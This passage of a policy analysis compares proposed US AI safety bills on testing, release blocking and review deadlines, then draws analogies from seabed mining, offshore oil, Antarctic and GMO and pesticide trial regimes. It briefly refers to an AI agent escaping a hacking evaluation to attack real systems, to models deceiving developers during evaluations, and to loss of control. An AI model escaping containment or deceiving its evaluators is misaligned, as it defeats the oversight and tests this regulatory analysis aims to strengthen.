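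- Anthropic has shared a draft of its own, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced it in both chambers in September. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) outlines it.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating an AI bill but have not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports what aides and others close to the talks told Reuters about it. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

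| Proposal | Does it cover tests? | Can it block a release? | What happens if the reviewer is late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Partly. Access for outside evaluators is not deployment, but an emergency order can halt development or internal use | Only by emergency order, for an imminent catastrophic risk | The emergency order lapses |
| American AI Security Act | It requires an NSA review before release; no permit for developers' own tests in the reported terms | Yes. Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release the model |
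| AI Kill Switch Act | No. It excludes incidents in red-teaming or other structured testing | Not beforehand. The Homeland Security Department can order a shutdown after an incident | No review before release in the reported terms |
| Senate draft | Unsettled. Negotiators disagree about who should run the tests | Yes, for certain models that the government judges unsafe | Unknown |
| Anthropic's draft | It requires developers to test; no permit for tests in the reported terms | Only if a federal judge agrees to halt the model | No deadline reported; the model presumably stays available until the judge rules |
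| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably. Developing certain advanced models needs authorisation | Yes. Deployment needs its own approval | Not reported |

### How the bills treat tests

The FRONTIER Act copies California's approach to outside evaluation. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The bill also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model. The statement contains little more than names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and nothing about any particular test. It does not work as a permit, because the filing provisions give officials no ground for refusing it.

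The bill's emergency powers could still cover a dangerous test. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines neither development nor internal use, but a developer's own testing would almost certainly count as one of them. The Secretary must find a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The July intrusions caused far less harm than this. The Secretary could act before such harm occurred, but after those intrusions would have needed to argue that the next escape might be far worse.

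The bill's reporting duty fits those incidents better. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model. The only exception for tests is when a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to provoke deception. That exception would not cover an agent that broke out of a hacking exercise, so its developer would probably have to report the escape.

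The AI Kill Switch Act has a much wider exemption. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, yet as written it might not cover a similar breach. It applies to incidents outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others, but the Hugging Face breach began inside an evaluation and involved an unreleased model. Some exemption makes sense because a hacking evaluation is supposed to produce attacks, and reporting each one to the Homeland Security Department would be pointless. But the exemption should depend on where the effects occur. An attack on a simulated company could remain exempt, while an attack on a real one would count as an incident even if it began in a test.

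The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a two-stage regime. As Tom's Guide describes it, a company would need authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models, and those models would also need approval before deployment. But the authorisation would cover building a model, not just testing it. The bill would also pause some advanced development and permanently ban superintelligence. A company that wanted only to find out whether an existing model was dangerous would have to do so under this broader authorisation.

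### How the bills would stop a release

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial modifications. The developer would also provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Release would generally depend on whether the developer carried out the agency's recommendations. This is close to release approval, although the agency's role is to recommend changes. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations cannot replace this review because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

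An older Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, would instead require developers to participate in testing. According to the text on congress.wiki, it would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with the duties it places on developers. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. Such a rule makes it costly to refuse a test, but whether it prevents the release of a model that does badly depends on what consequences the law attaches to the result.

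The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. They must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verification organisation that reports on their risk management at least every six months. Release does not depend on the organisation's assessment. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

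The Secretary could then issue a written emergency order. The order could be limited to particular people, purposes or channels of access, or apply only when specified safeguards are absent. The Secretary could therefore bar a release while letting the developer continue contained tests, or stop a particular kind of test while leaving the product on sale.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have tools to push companies into closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This criticism is fair, because a wide range of models could draw a critical report from a verifier without being worrying enough for an emergency order under the bill.

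Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would also restrict the methods that the administration used in June. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. All other agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. The grounds for a halt would be similar in scale to those in the FRONTIER Act and would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this because the government took its models offline. Still, a judge would provide the independent check that the Center for American Progress found missing.

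The FRONTIER Act would leave the decision with the Secretary and allow a court to review it afterwards. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's work with a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future government might avoid this limit by giving a different reason for a restriction. For example, if officials justified an export control by the need to keep a model from foreign nationals, there could be a long argument about whether the control rested "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk.

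Less is known about the Senate draft. It would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let them challenge a blocked release in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that companies had taken reasonable steps. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz has since said he hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

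### What happens when the government is late

The FRONTIER Act's deadlines can leave the Secretary little time to issue a final order. A provisional emergency order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses day 45, the developer can resume. The Secretary cannot then issue a final order, because that requires a provisional one in force, and can issue a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding that the danger still exists.

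This is a sensible limit on an emergency power, which officials might otherwise leave in place indefinitely. But the limit would cause a problem if the evidence took longer to gather than the law allows. The developer's tests may be the best source of that evidence, so an order that also suspended testing could prevent the Secretary from justifying its renewal.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model before an ordinary release, with a possible extension of 30 more. If the government did not finish the review in time, the developer could release the model. The NSA might complete one deep examination in the first 30 days, but it might not have enough staff if several developers submitted models in the same month.

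The invented numbers from earlier illustrate how much tacit approval could reduce the value of testing. An accurate test was worth 8 if the authority acted on the result, and −12 if the developer released the model regardless. If the NSA is late in one case out of five and the developer releases the model each time, the average value falls to 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 12 = 4. If a late review blocked the release instead, each late case would be worth −1, because the test would still have used resources, and the average would be 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 1 = 6.2. With tacit approval, the scheme becomes worse than refusing every model once the NSA is late in more than 40% of cases.

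These figures leave out one advantage of tacit approval, that an agency cannot use inaction to block a company it dislikes. After the events of June, developers have reason to want that protection. But tacit approval is much safer for tests than for releases. Under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, an authority's silence lets a company begin a supervised, time-limited trial whose decisions it must be able to reverse. Under the American AI Security Act, silence would let a company release a model before the NSA had finished reviewing it, and if the company published the weights, nobody could recall them.

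## How does resource law separate exploration from extraction?

The American AI bills mostly don't specify what a developer would be entitled to after a good test. Lawmakers have had to settle the equivalent question for mining, because exploration costs a great deal and earns nothing. A company that pays for years of surveys wants some assurance that it will be allowed to mine what it finds. But if the authority promises too much at the start, it may be unable to refuse permission when the surveys reveal problems.

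Four regimes strike this balance differently. Three are in force. The fourth, a treaty for Antarctica, never took effect, but it distinguished the stages with unusual precision.

| Regime | What an explorer may do | Its claim on extraction | New evidence before extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| International seabed | Survey, take samples and, after a review, test mining machines | Priority over other applicants for the same area | An assessment of the effects of mining; the detailed rules are unfinished |
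| US law on the international seabed | Survey, and take enough minerals to design and test equipment | A right to a permit if otherwise eligible | A recovery plan and environmental findings, which may now come from the original application |
| US offshore oil and gas | Make shallow surveys under a lease; drill once the government approves a plan | Priority in submitting plans | A development and production plan, drawing on the results of drilling |
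| Antarctica (never in force) | Prospect without a permit; drill with one | None from prospecting; a conditional right to develop from an exploration permit | Changes to the plan, and any effects that nobody had foreseen |

### Exploration contracts on the international seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts the minerals beneath international waters under the control of the International Seabed Authority, whose members are all the parties to the convention. A 1994 agreement revised the mining provisions to meet the objections of developed countries. Mining companies are mostly interested in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized rocks that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The nodules lie four to six kilometres down, many of them in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico.

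A company sponsored by a member state can obtain an exploration contract for 15 years, with extensions of up to five years at a time. The Authority's regulations define exploration to include searching for deposits, analysing them, and using and testing the equipment that would collect, carry and process the nodules. Exploitation means recovering nodules for commercial purposes. An explorer can therefore test a mining machine on the seabed but cannot begin commercial production.

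The contract gives the company exclusive rights to explore its area. Under Article 10 of the convention's Annex III, the company also has priority if it later applies to mine there, although the Authority can withdraw that priority if the company's performance has been unsatisfactory. This priority stops a rival from waiting for the survey results and then taking the site, but it does not oblige the Authority to let anyone mine.

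The company needs approval for a new plan of work before it can mine, and its application must assess the environmental effects of mining. Exploration should supply the baseline for that assessment, a record of the seabed before anyone disturbs it, but it does not always do so. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes a review of the explorers' work by the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, an expert body. The Commission found that most explorers were carrying out their plans satisfactorily, but many needed to explain better how their studies would support a future impact assessment. Many had also spent much less than projected, which they blamed on the absence of rules for mining. An explorer that doesn't know what evidence a mining application will need has less reason to pay for collecting it.

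Testing a collector, the most disruptive kind of exploration, requires a separate review in addition to the exploration contract. The Commission's recommendations call for the explorer to submit an environmental impact statement at least a year before the test, and the Commission then examines the statement.

Two companies have tested large collectors under this arrangement. In spring 2021 Global Sea Mineral Resources, a Belgian company, drove a 25-tonne prototype called Patania II across the seabed in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The machine came loose from its cable, and the crew recovered it several days later. Scientists from a European research project monitored the sediment it stirred up. Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, ran a more extensive test with its partner Allseas in autumn 2022. They collected nodules and lifted about 3,000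 tonnes of them to a ship through a pipe more than four kilometres long.

These trials produced evidence that surveys could not, because measuring how much sediment a machine stirs up requires running it. Neither trial gave its operator a right to start production. But the 2022 trial operated a complete small mine, which differed from a commercial one only in its short duration and its purpose.

### Deadlines at the Seabed Authority

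The 1994 agreement limits how long the Authority can delay writing mining rules. If a company intends to apply for a mining contract, its government can request the rules, and the Council, the Authority's 36-member executive body, then has two years to finish them. If the Council misses the deadline while an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application under whatever rules and principles exist.

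Nauru made such a request in 2021. TRT World's *UN to accept applications from firms that want to mine ocean's floor* reports that the Council prepared to accept applications starting on 9 July 2023, although its rules were unfinished. Lawyers disagree about whether the Council would then have to approve them. Read literally, the clause requires approval, but some argue that a duty to consider an application must include the power to refuse it. Brazil told the Council that existing science was insufficient to approve any project in international waters, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to approve.

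Another provision favours the applicant even after the Authority has adopted its rules. If the Commission recommends a plan of work, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the chambers into which the agreement divides the members. If the Council takes no decision, normally within 60 days, the plan counts as approved. This tacit approval applies to mining as well as to exploration. To stop a few hostile governments from blocking every application, the drafters made it hard for a divided Council to refuse one.

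The mining rules were still unfinished in late 2026. The Council failed again to complete them in July, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported some progress, including on test and pilot mining, and 46 countries that want a moratorium or a pause. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had hoped to finish the rules by the end of the year, as Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* reported in March. But the Council does not plan to meet again until March 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

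At the July meeting, the Council extended three exploration contracts, including NORI's. The Authority was investigating whether NORI had complied with its contract, and many governments wanted to keep the extension separate from the investigation. France, Germany and others declared that the extension would not limit what the Authority could do once the investigation ended.

NORI and a sister company had meanwhile taken the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On 18 July the Chamber ordered the Authority to give them information they had requested about the investigation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) explains that the judges found the companies plausibly had a right to due process, including a right to know the case against them and to respond.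 The orders do not decide who is right, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) points out. They suggest that an explorer acquires procedural rights along with its contract, and that an authority must therefore follow due process when acting on bad performance.

### One American application for two permissions

The compliance dispute follows The Metals Company's decision to seek permission from the United States, which never joined the convention. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets American citizens and companies explore and mine the international seabed with permission from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Carvalho considers any such unilateral mining a violation of international law, but the US government regards it as a freedom of the high seas.

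An exploration licence under the Act allows the holder to conduct surveys and to take whatever quantity of minerals it needs to design, build and test its equipment. Commercial recovery requires a separate permit. The Act defines commercial recovery as recovering minerals at a substantial rate, mainly to sell or use them for profit.

The licence gives its holder a stronger claim than the one the Seabed Authority gives. The first company to file a substantially complete licence application gets priority for an area. The Act says that the licence "shall entitle the holder, if otherwise eligible" to a recovery permit. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), which sets out and explains the agency's new rule, describes this entitlement as protection for investors. Exploration brings in no income, so a company needs to know that the agency cannot arbitrarily turn it away afterwards. NOAA concludes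 that it has no discretion to refuse a permit to an eligible applicant.

Much then depends on who is eligible. Before it issues a permit, NOAA must find, among other things, that the mining cannot reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect on the environment. A company whose exploration revealed serious harm should fail that test despite its licence. The entitlement removes NOAA's general discretion to refuse a permit, but NOAA must still judge the evidence, so the outcome depends heavily on what evidence it has when it decides.

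Until this year, a company had to hold an exploration licence before it could apply for a permit. Each application had its own environmental impact statement, in which a federal agency describes a project's likely effects and the alternatives to it. The rule of 21 January 2026 adds a shorter route, in which a company submits an exploration plan and a recovery plan in one application. NOAA checks that the application is complete and certifies it. The agency then publishes a draft impact statement, which can cover both activities, takes public comments, and decides whether to issue the licence and the permit.

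The licence and the permit remain separate legal instruments, and NOAA can attach different conditions to each. The company must still provide two plans. NOAA can prepare a second or supplementary impact statement if a case calls for one. It can also tighten the conditions later to protect the environment, or suspend activities in an emergency. A company that prefers the old sequence can still apply for a licence alone.

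The rule makes a bigger change to the evidence a company must provide. A company using the combined route must show that it can proceed to commercial recovery promptly and diligently, and it can rely on exploration by its affiliates. NOAA deleted draft wording that could have implied that past exploration was necessary. When the company applies, its estimate of the deposit and its environmental monitoring plan may both be preliminary. The company may also explain why it does not need to design and test a mining system first. NOAA could therefore approve mining before anyone has done the exploration proposed in the same application.

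### NOAA's reasons and its critics

NOAA argues mainly that the industry has matured. It says the state of the technology and the need for information made the sequence necessary in the 1980s. Since then, companies and governments have mapped large areas in detail, underwater robots have made exploration faster, and at least two companies are promoting prototype collectors. NOAA foresaw this possibility in 1986 and reserved a section of its regulations for a combined process. It also argues that the Act never required the sequence, and that Congress told it to run its reviews concurrently where practicable.

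Critics replied that Congress had created two instruments so that exploration could inform the decision on mining. Without exploration, they argued, nobody can properly assess the effects of mining or compare realistic alternatives. They also objected that the public would have one opportunity to comment instead of two. On the industry's maturity, they pointed out that commercial deep-sea mining has never taken place anywhere, and that NOAA was mostly repeating its own reasoning from 1986.

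NOAA received 24,441 comments. Most were copies, and nearly all were hostile. Among the 1,736 individual submissions, 1,477 opposed the rule or seabed mining in general and 203 supported them. The agency called the rule procedural and answered that it already had a good environmental baseline from earlier studies, would prepare an impact statement for every application, and could hold extra hearings.

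NOAA has a reasonable case under the statute. The Act requires a plan for each activity but does not explicitly require one to follow the other. The strength of NOAA's case on the evidence depends on the applicant. A company that has surveyed the same site for a decade has already explored it, and making it wait for a licence to explore it again might produce no new knowledge. But the rule also admits companies that have done much less, and the critics' objection holds for them.

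NOAA's power to revise its conditions later does not fully answer that objection. A company has to convince NOAA that mining would be acceptable to get a permit, but once the permit is issued, NOAA has to justify any new restriction. By then the company may have bought ships, and a survey result that would have been enough to withhold the permit might not be enough to revoke it.

### What has happened to the applications

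The Metals Company's American subsidiary, TMC USA, submitted the first combined application the day after NOAA published the rule. It covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The company's earlier recovery permit application, from April 2025, covered about 25,000 square kilometres, according to Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026).

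NOAA found the new application substantially complete in March and fully compliant at the end of April. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* notes that the combined process allows data from the exploration phase to be used directly in the review of the recovery permit. Exploration did come first in this case, since TMC USA can draw on more than ten years of surveys and trials by The Metals Company and its partners, much of that work done under contracts with the Seabed Authority.

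A finding of full compliance moves the application to the next stage but does not approve it. At the July meeting in Jamaica, American officials told the Seabed Authority's Council that they had only announced that they had received applications and had taken no position on granting a licence. The company originally expected the process to finish by the end of March 2027. By 9 November it expected a decision by mid-December, as Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports. NOAA had never issued a recovery permit when it adopted the rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA Finalizes Changes to Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*, so this permit would be the first.

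Companies still use the older route of applying for exploration alone. In May NOAA certified a separate, exploration-only application from The Metals Company, covering about 122,000 square kilometres. The title of Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) is misleading, since certification only allows the agency to begin the impact statement. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. said in June that NOAA had found its exploration application substantially complete (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) names three further applicants for exploration licences. The combined route suits a company that already has a lot of data, but a newcomer may still want to secure its place in the queue before it pays for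 a mining plan.

### An oil lease without a right to produce

American law on offshore oil and gas divides the process more finely. In *Secretary of the Interior v. California* (1984), the Supreme Court described four stages:

1. The Interior Department draws up a five-year leasing programme.
2. The department sells leases to the highest bidders.
3. A company that has bought a lease submits an exploration plan, and may drill exploration wells once the department approves it.
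4. If the company finds oil or gas worth extracting, it submits a development and production plan and needs approval for that as well.

The case arose because California wanted a say in a lease sale off its coast. Federal law required activities "directly affecting" the coastal zone to be as consistent as practicable with the state's own coastal programme. By five votes to four, the Court held that selling a lease had no such direct effect, because the lease itself allowed the buyer to do so little. The buyer could carry out surveys that went no deeper than 300 feet (about 90 metres) into the seabed and had no significant environmental impact. Beyond that, the lease gave the buyer only priority in submitting plans. If the department rejected the plans, exploration or development could go no further.

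Congress had created this separation only a few years earlier. Before 1978 the statute did not specify which rights to explore or produce came with a lease. The 1978 amendments made each approval after the lease sale a separate decision, based on its own information. A production plan must describe the facilities, the safety and environmental safeguards, and the expected rate of production. The department must prepare a full environmental impact statement at this stage at least once in each region outside the Gulf of Mexico. By then exploration wells have shown where the oil is and how much there is, which nobody knew when the department sold the lease.

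The Secretary of the Interior must approve an exploration plan within 30 days if it meets the statutory tests. The Secretary can reject a production plan only on certain grounds, such as exceptional geological conditions that make safe operation impossible, and the refused company may have a claim for compensation.

The four dissenting justices thought that the majority had missed the practical importance of a lease sale, which starts the process that leads to production. Congress largely agreed. In 1990 it amended the coastal law so that states could review lease sales too, but it left the four stages in place. The two views of a lease are compatible, because a lease authorises no production but selling one makes production much more likely.

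The same argument has now come up over seabed minerals in American waters. Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. In August, two groups had sued over the lease sale planned off American Samoa. According to Legal 500, they argue that the federal fisheries agency cleared the sale without analysing how the exploration, testing and mining that would follow might affect endangered species.

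### Antarctica: from three stages to a ban

The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, which governments adopted in Wellington in June 1988, separated prospecting, exploration and development. Prospecting meant using maps, remote sensing and small samples to look for promising areas. A company could drill no deeper than 25 metres at this stage unless the convention's commission set another limit. The company didn't need a permit from the commission to prospect, but its sponsoring government had to give nine months' notice. Prospecting gave the company no right to any minerals.

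Exploration meant drilling and excavating to measure a particular deposit, and it was much harder to begin. The commission first had to agree by consensus to open the area. A smaller committee would then examine the company's plans, including how it meant to develop the deposit later. If the committee agreed, the company would receive an exploration permit, which gave it exclusive rights to explore the deposit and, subject to a further decision, to develop it.

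The company had to apply for a development permit to get that further decision. The committee would consider whether the company had changed its plans, and whether those changes or better knowledge revealed unforeseen environmental effects. Limiting the review in this way would have saved the committee from repeating work. But it would have made the exploration permit very important, since it would have been hard to reconsider effects that the committee had foreseen and accepted before drilling.

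The convention never entered into force. Australia and France turned against it in 1989, and it could not take effect without them because both claim territory in Antarctica. Governments instead signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection in 1991. Article 7, in force since 1998, prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research. From 2048 certain parties can call a conference to review the protocol, but they cannot lift the ban unless a binding regime for mineral activities is in force.

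The rules for Antarctica therefore permit investigation but not extraction, which removes most of the commercial reason to move from one to the other. Defining investigation is still a problem, because a seismic survey for a geologist's paper can look much like one for an oil company. The protocol distinguishes them by purpose, which an inspector cannot tell from the ship's equipment.

### What holds the stages apart and what joins them

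Permission to explore and permission to extract are separate decisions only if the authority learns something after granting the first and can still refuse the second. Offshore oil law provides for both conditions. NOAA's combined route keeps two documents but may leave the authority no time to learn anything between them.

An explorer's claim can also limit the authority's power to refuse extraction if it includes an entitlement to extract, rather than only priority over rivals. Companies seem willing to explore with priority alone, since NORI and others have spent more than a decade exploring the international seabed without any promise that they could mine. But their recent spending cuts suggest that they at least want to know the rules for a mining application. An authority can tell them what evidence it will need without committing to approve the application.

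A limit on exploration works best when someone can measure compliance. An inspector can check whether a drill went below 25 metres. Deciding whether a company recovered nodules "at a substantial rate" or "for commercial purposes" takes judgement, and a company may reasonably disagree with its regulator.

Pilot mining is the hardest activity to classify as exploration or extraction. On the international seabed, a test of a complete mining system can count as exploration, so the Seabed Authority can see the results before it decides whether to allow mining. The Antarctic convention classed pilot projects as development, so a company would have needed a development permit before running one. That rule would have prevented damage from pilots, but the committee would have had to decide on the permit without their results. The Seabed Authority's separate review of collector tests is a useful compromise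 because it allows the tests during exploration without treating the exploration contract as permission for them.

Inaction has different effects in each regime. An American oil company cannot produce until the department approves its plan, so a slow department delays production. At the Seabed Authority, the Council may approve a mine by default if it fails to reach a decision. The two-year rule could even force the Council to decide before it has settled what evidence to ask for.

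Finally, an explorer can take its evidence to another regulator. NORI's exploration contracts gave it no right to mine, and its parent company then asked the United States for permission to do so. Greenpeace complained to the Council in July that data from NORI's international contract had directly informed the American applications. Keeping such data secret would be a poor remedy, because other scientists need it to check the companies' claims. The Authority can penalise a company that breaks its exploration contract, but it cannot make NOAA refuse the permit.

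## How does environmental law separate field trials from general use?

A field trial of a modified crop or a new pesticide releases something that may spread, whereas surveying a mineral deposit has little effect beyond the site. Permission for the trial therefore has to control a hazard as well as ensure that the trial produces evidence. Testing an AI agent that can attack real computers raises the same difficulty.

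### Modified organisms in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) has separate procedures for testing and marketing genetically modified organisms. Part B covers releasing an organism into the environment for any purpose other than placing it on the market, in practice mostly for research trials. Part C covers placing it on the market, defined as making it available to someone else, whether or not they pay. Work in a laboratory or a sealed greenhouse falls outside both parts, because the directive defines a release as introducing an organism into the environment without specific containment measures.

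Giving seed to a partner for an approved trial does not count as placing it on the market. Without that exception, a company would need permission to sell a crop before a university could help test it. California's SB 53 makes a similar exception for outsiders who evaluate an AI model.

To run a trial, a company applies to the national authority of the country where it will take place. The application describes the organism, the site, the staff and their training. It also includes an environmental risk assessment, a monitoring plan, and plans for waste and emergencies. The authority has 90 days to answer, not counting time spent waiting for further information. It must also consult the public, which can add up to 30 days. The company cannot start until it has written consent, even if the authority misses its deadline.

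If the company learns of a new risk after receiving consent, or something unintended happens during the trial, it must immediately take protective measures and tell the authority. The authority can then change the conditions or end the trial. After the trial, the company reports what it found about risks to health and the environment, with particular attention to any product for which it plans to seek approval later.

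Article 6(9) separates the two permissions by requiring governments to ensure that nobody markets material from a trial crop without consent under Part C. A farmer who hosts a trial of modified maize cannot sell the harvest as animal feed without that consent, even if the trial went well.

An application under Part C must include the results of earlier trials, even those the company ran outside the EU. The national authority has 90 days to write an assessment. If it concludes that the product should not be sold, it rejects the application. If it is in favour, other governments and the European Commission have 60 days to object, and up to 105 days in total to settle any disagreement with the authority. Unresolved objections are decided at EU level. A lack of objections from other governments therefore helps the applicant only after one authority has examined the evidence and supported the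 application.

A weakness of this arrangement is that a company that gets an unfavourable assessment can withdraw and apply in another member state, much as The Metals Company turned to NOAA after exploring under the Seabed Authority. Unlike in that case, the other EU governments can object to whatever the new authority proposes.

Trial consent covers specified releases in one country, whereas marketing consent originally opened the whole EU market. Since a 2015 amendment, a member state can ban the cultivation of an approved crop on its own territory. Marketing consent lasts at most ten years before it needs renewal. Applied Microbiology International, a scientific society, describes a proposal to give modified micro-organisms marketing consents of unlimited duration. This would save companies paperwork, but it would also end the renewals at which the authority considers new evidence and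 monitoring results.

### Loosening containment step by step

Under the directive's recitals, a developer should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if the health and environmental evaluation of earlier steps supports it. A modified crop might go from a sealed greenhouse to a small fenced plot, then to larger plots in several regions, and only then to farms. The recitals also rule out considering a product for sale before it has had satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems its use could affect.

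Recitals guide how courts and officials read a law but are not binding alone. The principle gets much of its legal force from the articles that require consent for each trial and require marketing applications to include trial results. Under these articles, an authority sees some evidence from a small release before it decides on a large one.

The principle can also make later trials easier. Under Article 7, once authorities have enough experience of releasing certain organisms in certain ecosystems, they can agree to ask for less information about similar trials, though the company still needs written consent. An authority can also accept one application for several trials of the same organism for the same purpose over a defined period, so it doesn't have to review each site separately.

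Small trials, however, are poor at revealing rare events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modified crop has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spreading beyond a field in a season. A company that grows it on 20 plots for two seasons has a 96% chance of seeing no spread (0.999⁴⁰). If farmers then plant 50,000 fields, the crop will spread from about 50 of them each season. Forty results without spread would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as 7% per field each season. Another 40 such results would lower that limit only to about 4%, still far above the true risk of 0.1%.

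The directive deals with this partly by requiring companies to monitor products after sale. Monitoring can show that an organism has spread, but it is a safeguard only if someone can still remove the organism. According to the directive's recitals, the effects of a release may be irreversible, whether the release is experimental or commercial. The case for moving in steps is therefore strongest for harms that show up early and in proportion to the size of the trial.

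### Experimental pesticides in the United States

A company generally cannot sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it, and registration requires field data. Section 5 of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act therefore provides for an experimental use permit. The EPA explains that the permit sets limited conditions for transporting, applying and disposing of the pesticide used in the tests.

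An ordinary applicant can get a permit only if it needs one to gather information for registering a pesticide. The agency must issue the permit or explain its refusal within 120 days of receiving a complete application, according to OpenJurist's *7 USC 136c*, and a refused applicant has 30 days to correct the application or ask for a waiver. A separate provision lets the agency issue permits to agricultural research agencies and educational institutions (FindLaw, *7 U.S.C. § 136c*). These permits normally last no more than a year, and only the permit holder may use the pesticide, and only for experiments.

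The detailed rules are in Part 172 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A trial normally needs no permit if it covers no more than 10 acres (about four hectares) of land in total for a particular pest, or one acre of water. To qualify, the tester must destroy any food crop from the trial or feed it only to experimental animals, unless a legal limit for the pesticide's residue on that crop already exists.

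Acreage is a reasonable measure of risk for a chemical, because a small plot receives a small dose, but it is much less useful for something that reproduces. The regulations therefore require notice to the EPA before even a small outdoor trial of certain genetically modified microbes used as pesticides.

For a larger trial, the applicant states how much pesticide it will use, on which crops, on how many acres in each state and when. It also explains who will supervise the work and what will happen to any leftover product. The agency can add other limits to protect health and the environment.

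The permit also controls who may receive the pesticide. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 40. Protection of Environment § 40.172.2 General*, the company can distribute it only through participants in the programme, who may use it only on a cooperator's site. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a cooperator as someone who allows the pesticide to be used on a site they own or control. The label must say that the product is for experimental use only. An inspector who finds the pesticide in a shop therefore knows that someone has broken the rules, without having to work out what the company intended.

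Destroying the treated crop from a trial of several hundred acres could cost more than the trial itself. If residues might remain on food, the EPA can set a temporary residue limit before issuing the permit. The farmer can then sell a crop that meets the limit, even though the pesticide is not yet on general sale. European trial crops cannot be sold without consent under Part C.

The permit lasts for a fixed period suited to the crop and the testing programme. The company must report adverse effects immediately and send a final report within 180 days of the permit's expiry. PolicyRisk's *Title 7, §136c* adds that the agency can revoke the permit if the company breaks its terms or if the terms fail to prevent harm. For a new chemical, the agency can require environmental studies during the permit period, and it must have the results before it registers the product. The company therefore cannot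 sell the pesticide until it completes the studies, which gives it a strong reason to finish them even after it has shown that the product kills insects.

### Ocean fertilisation: research with nothing after it

The third regime, which covers ocean fertilisation, permits experiments but has no procedure for approving general use. Ocean fertilisation means adding iron or another nutrient to the sea to make plankton grow. Plankton absorb carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon may sink when they die. The plankton blooms can also be toxic, use up oxygen or disrupt food webs, and currents carry these effects across borders.

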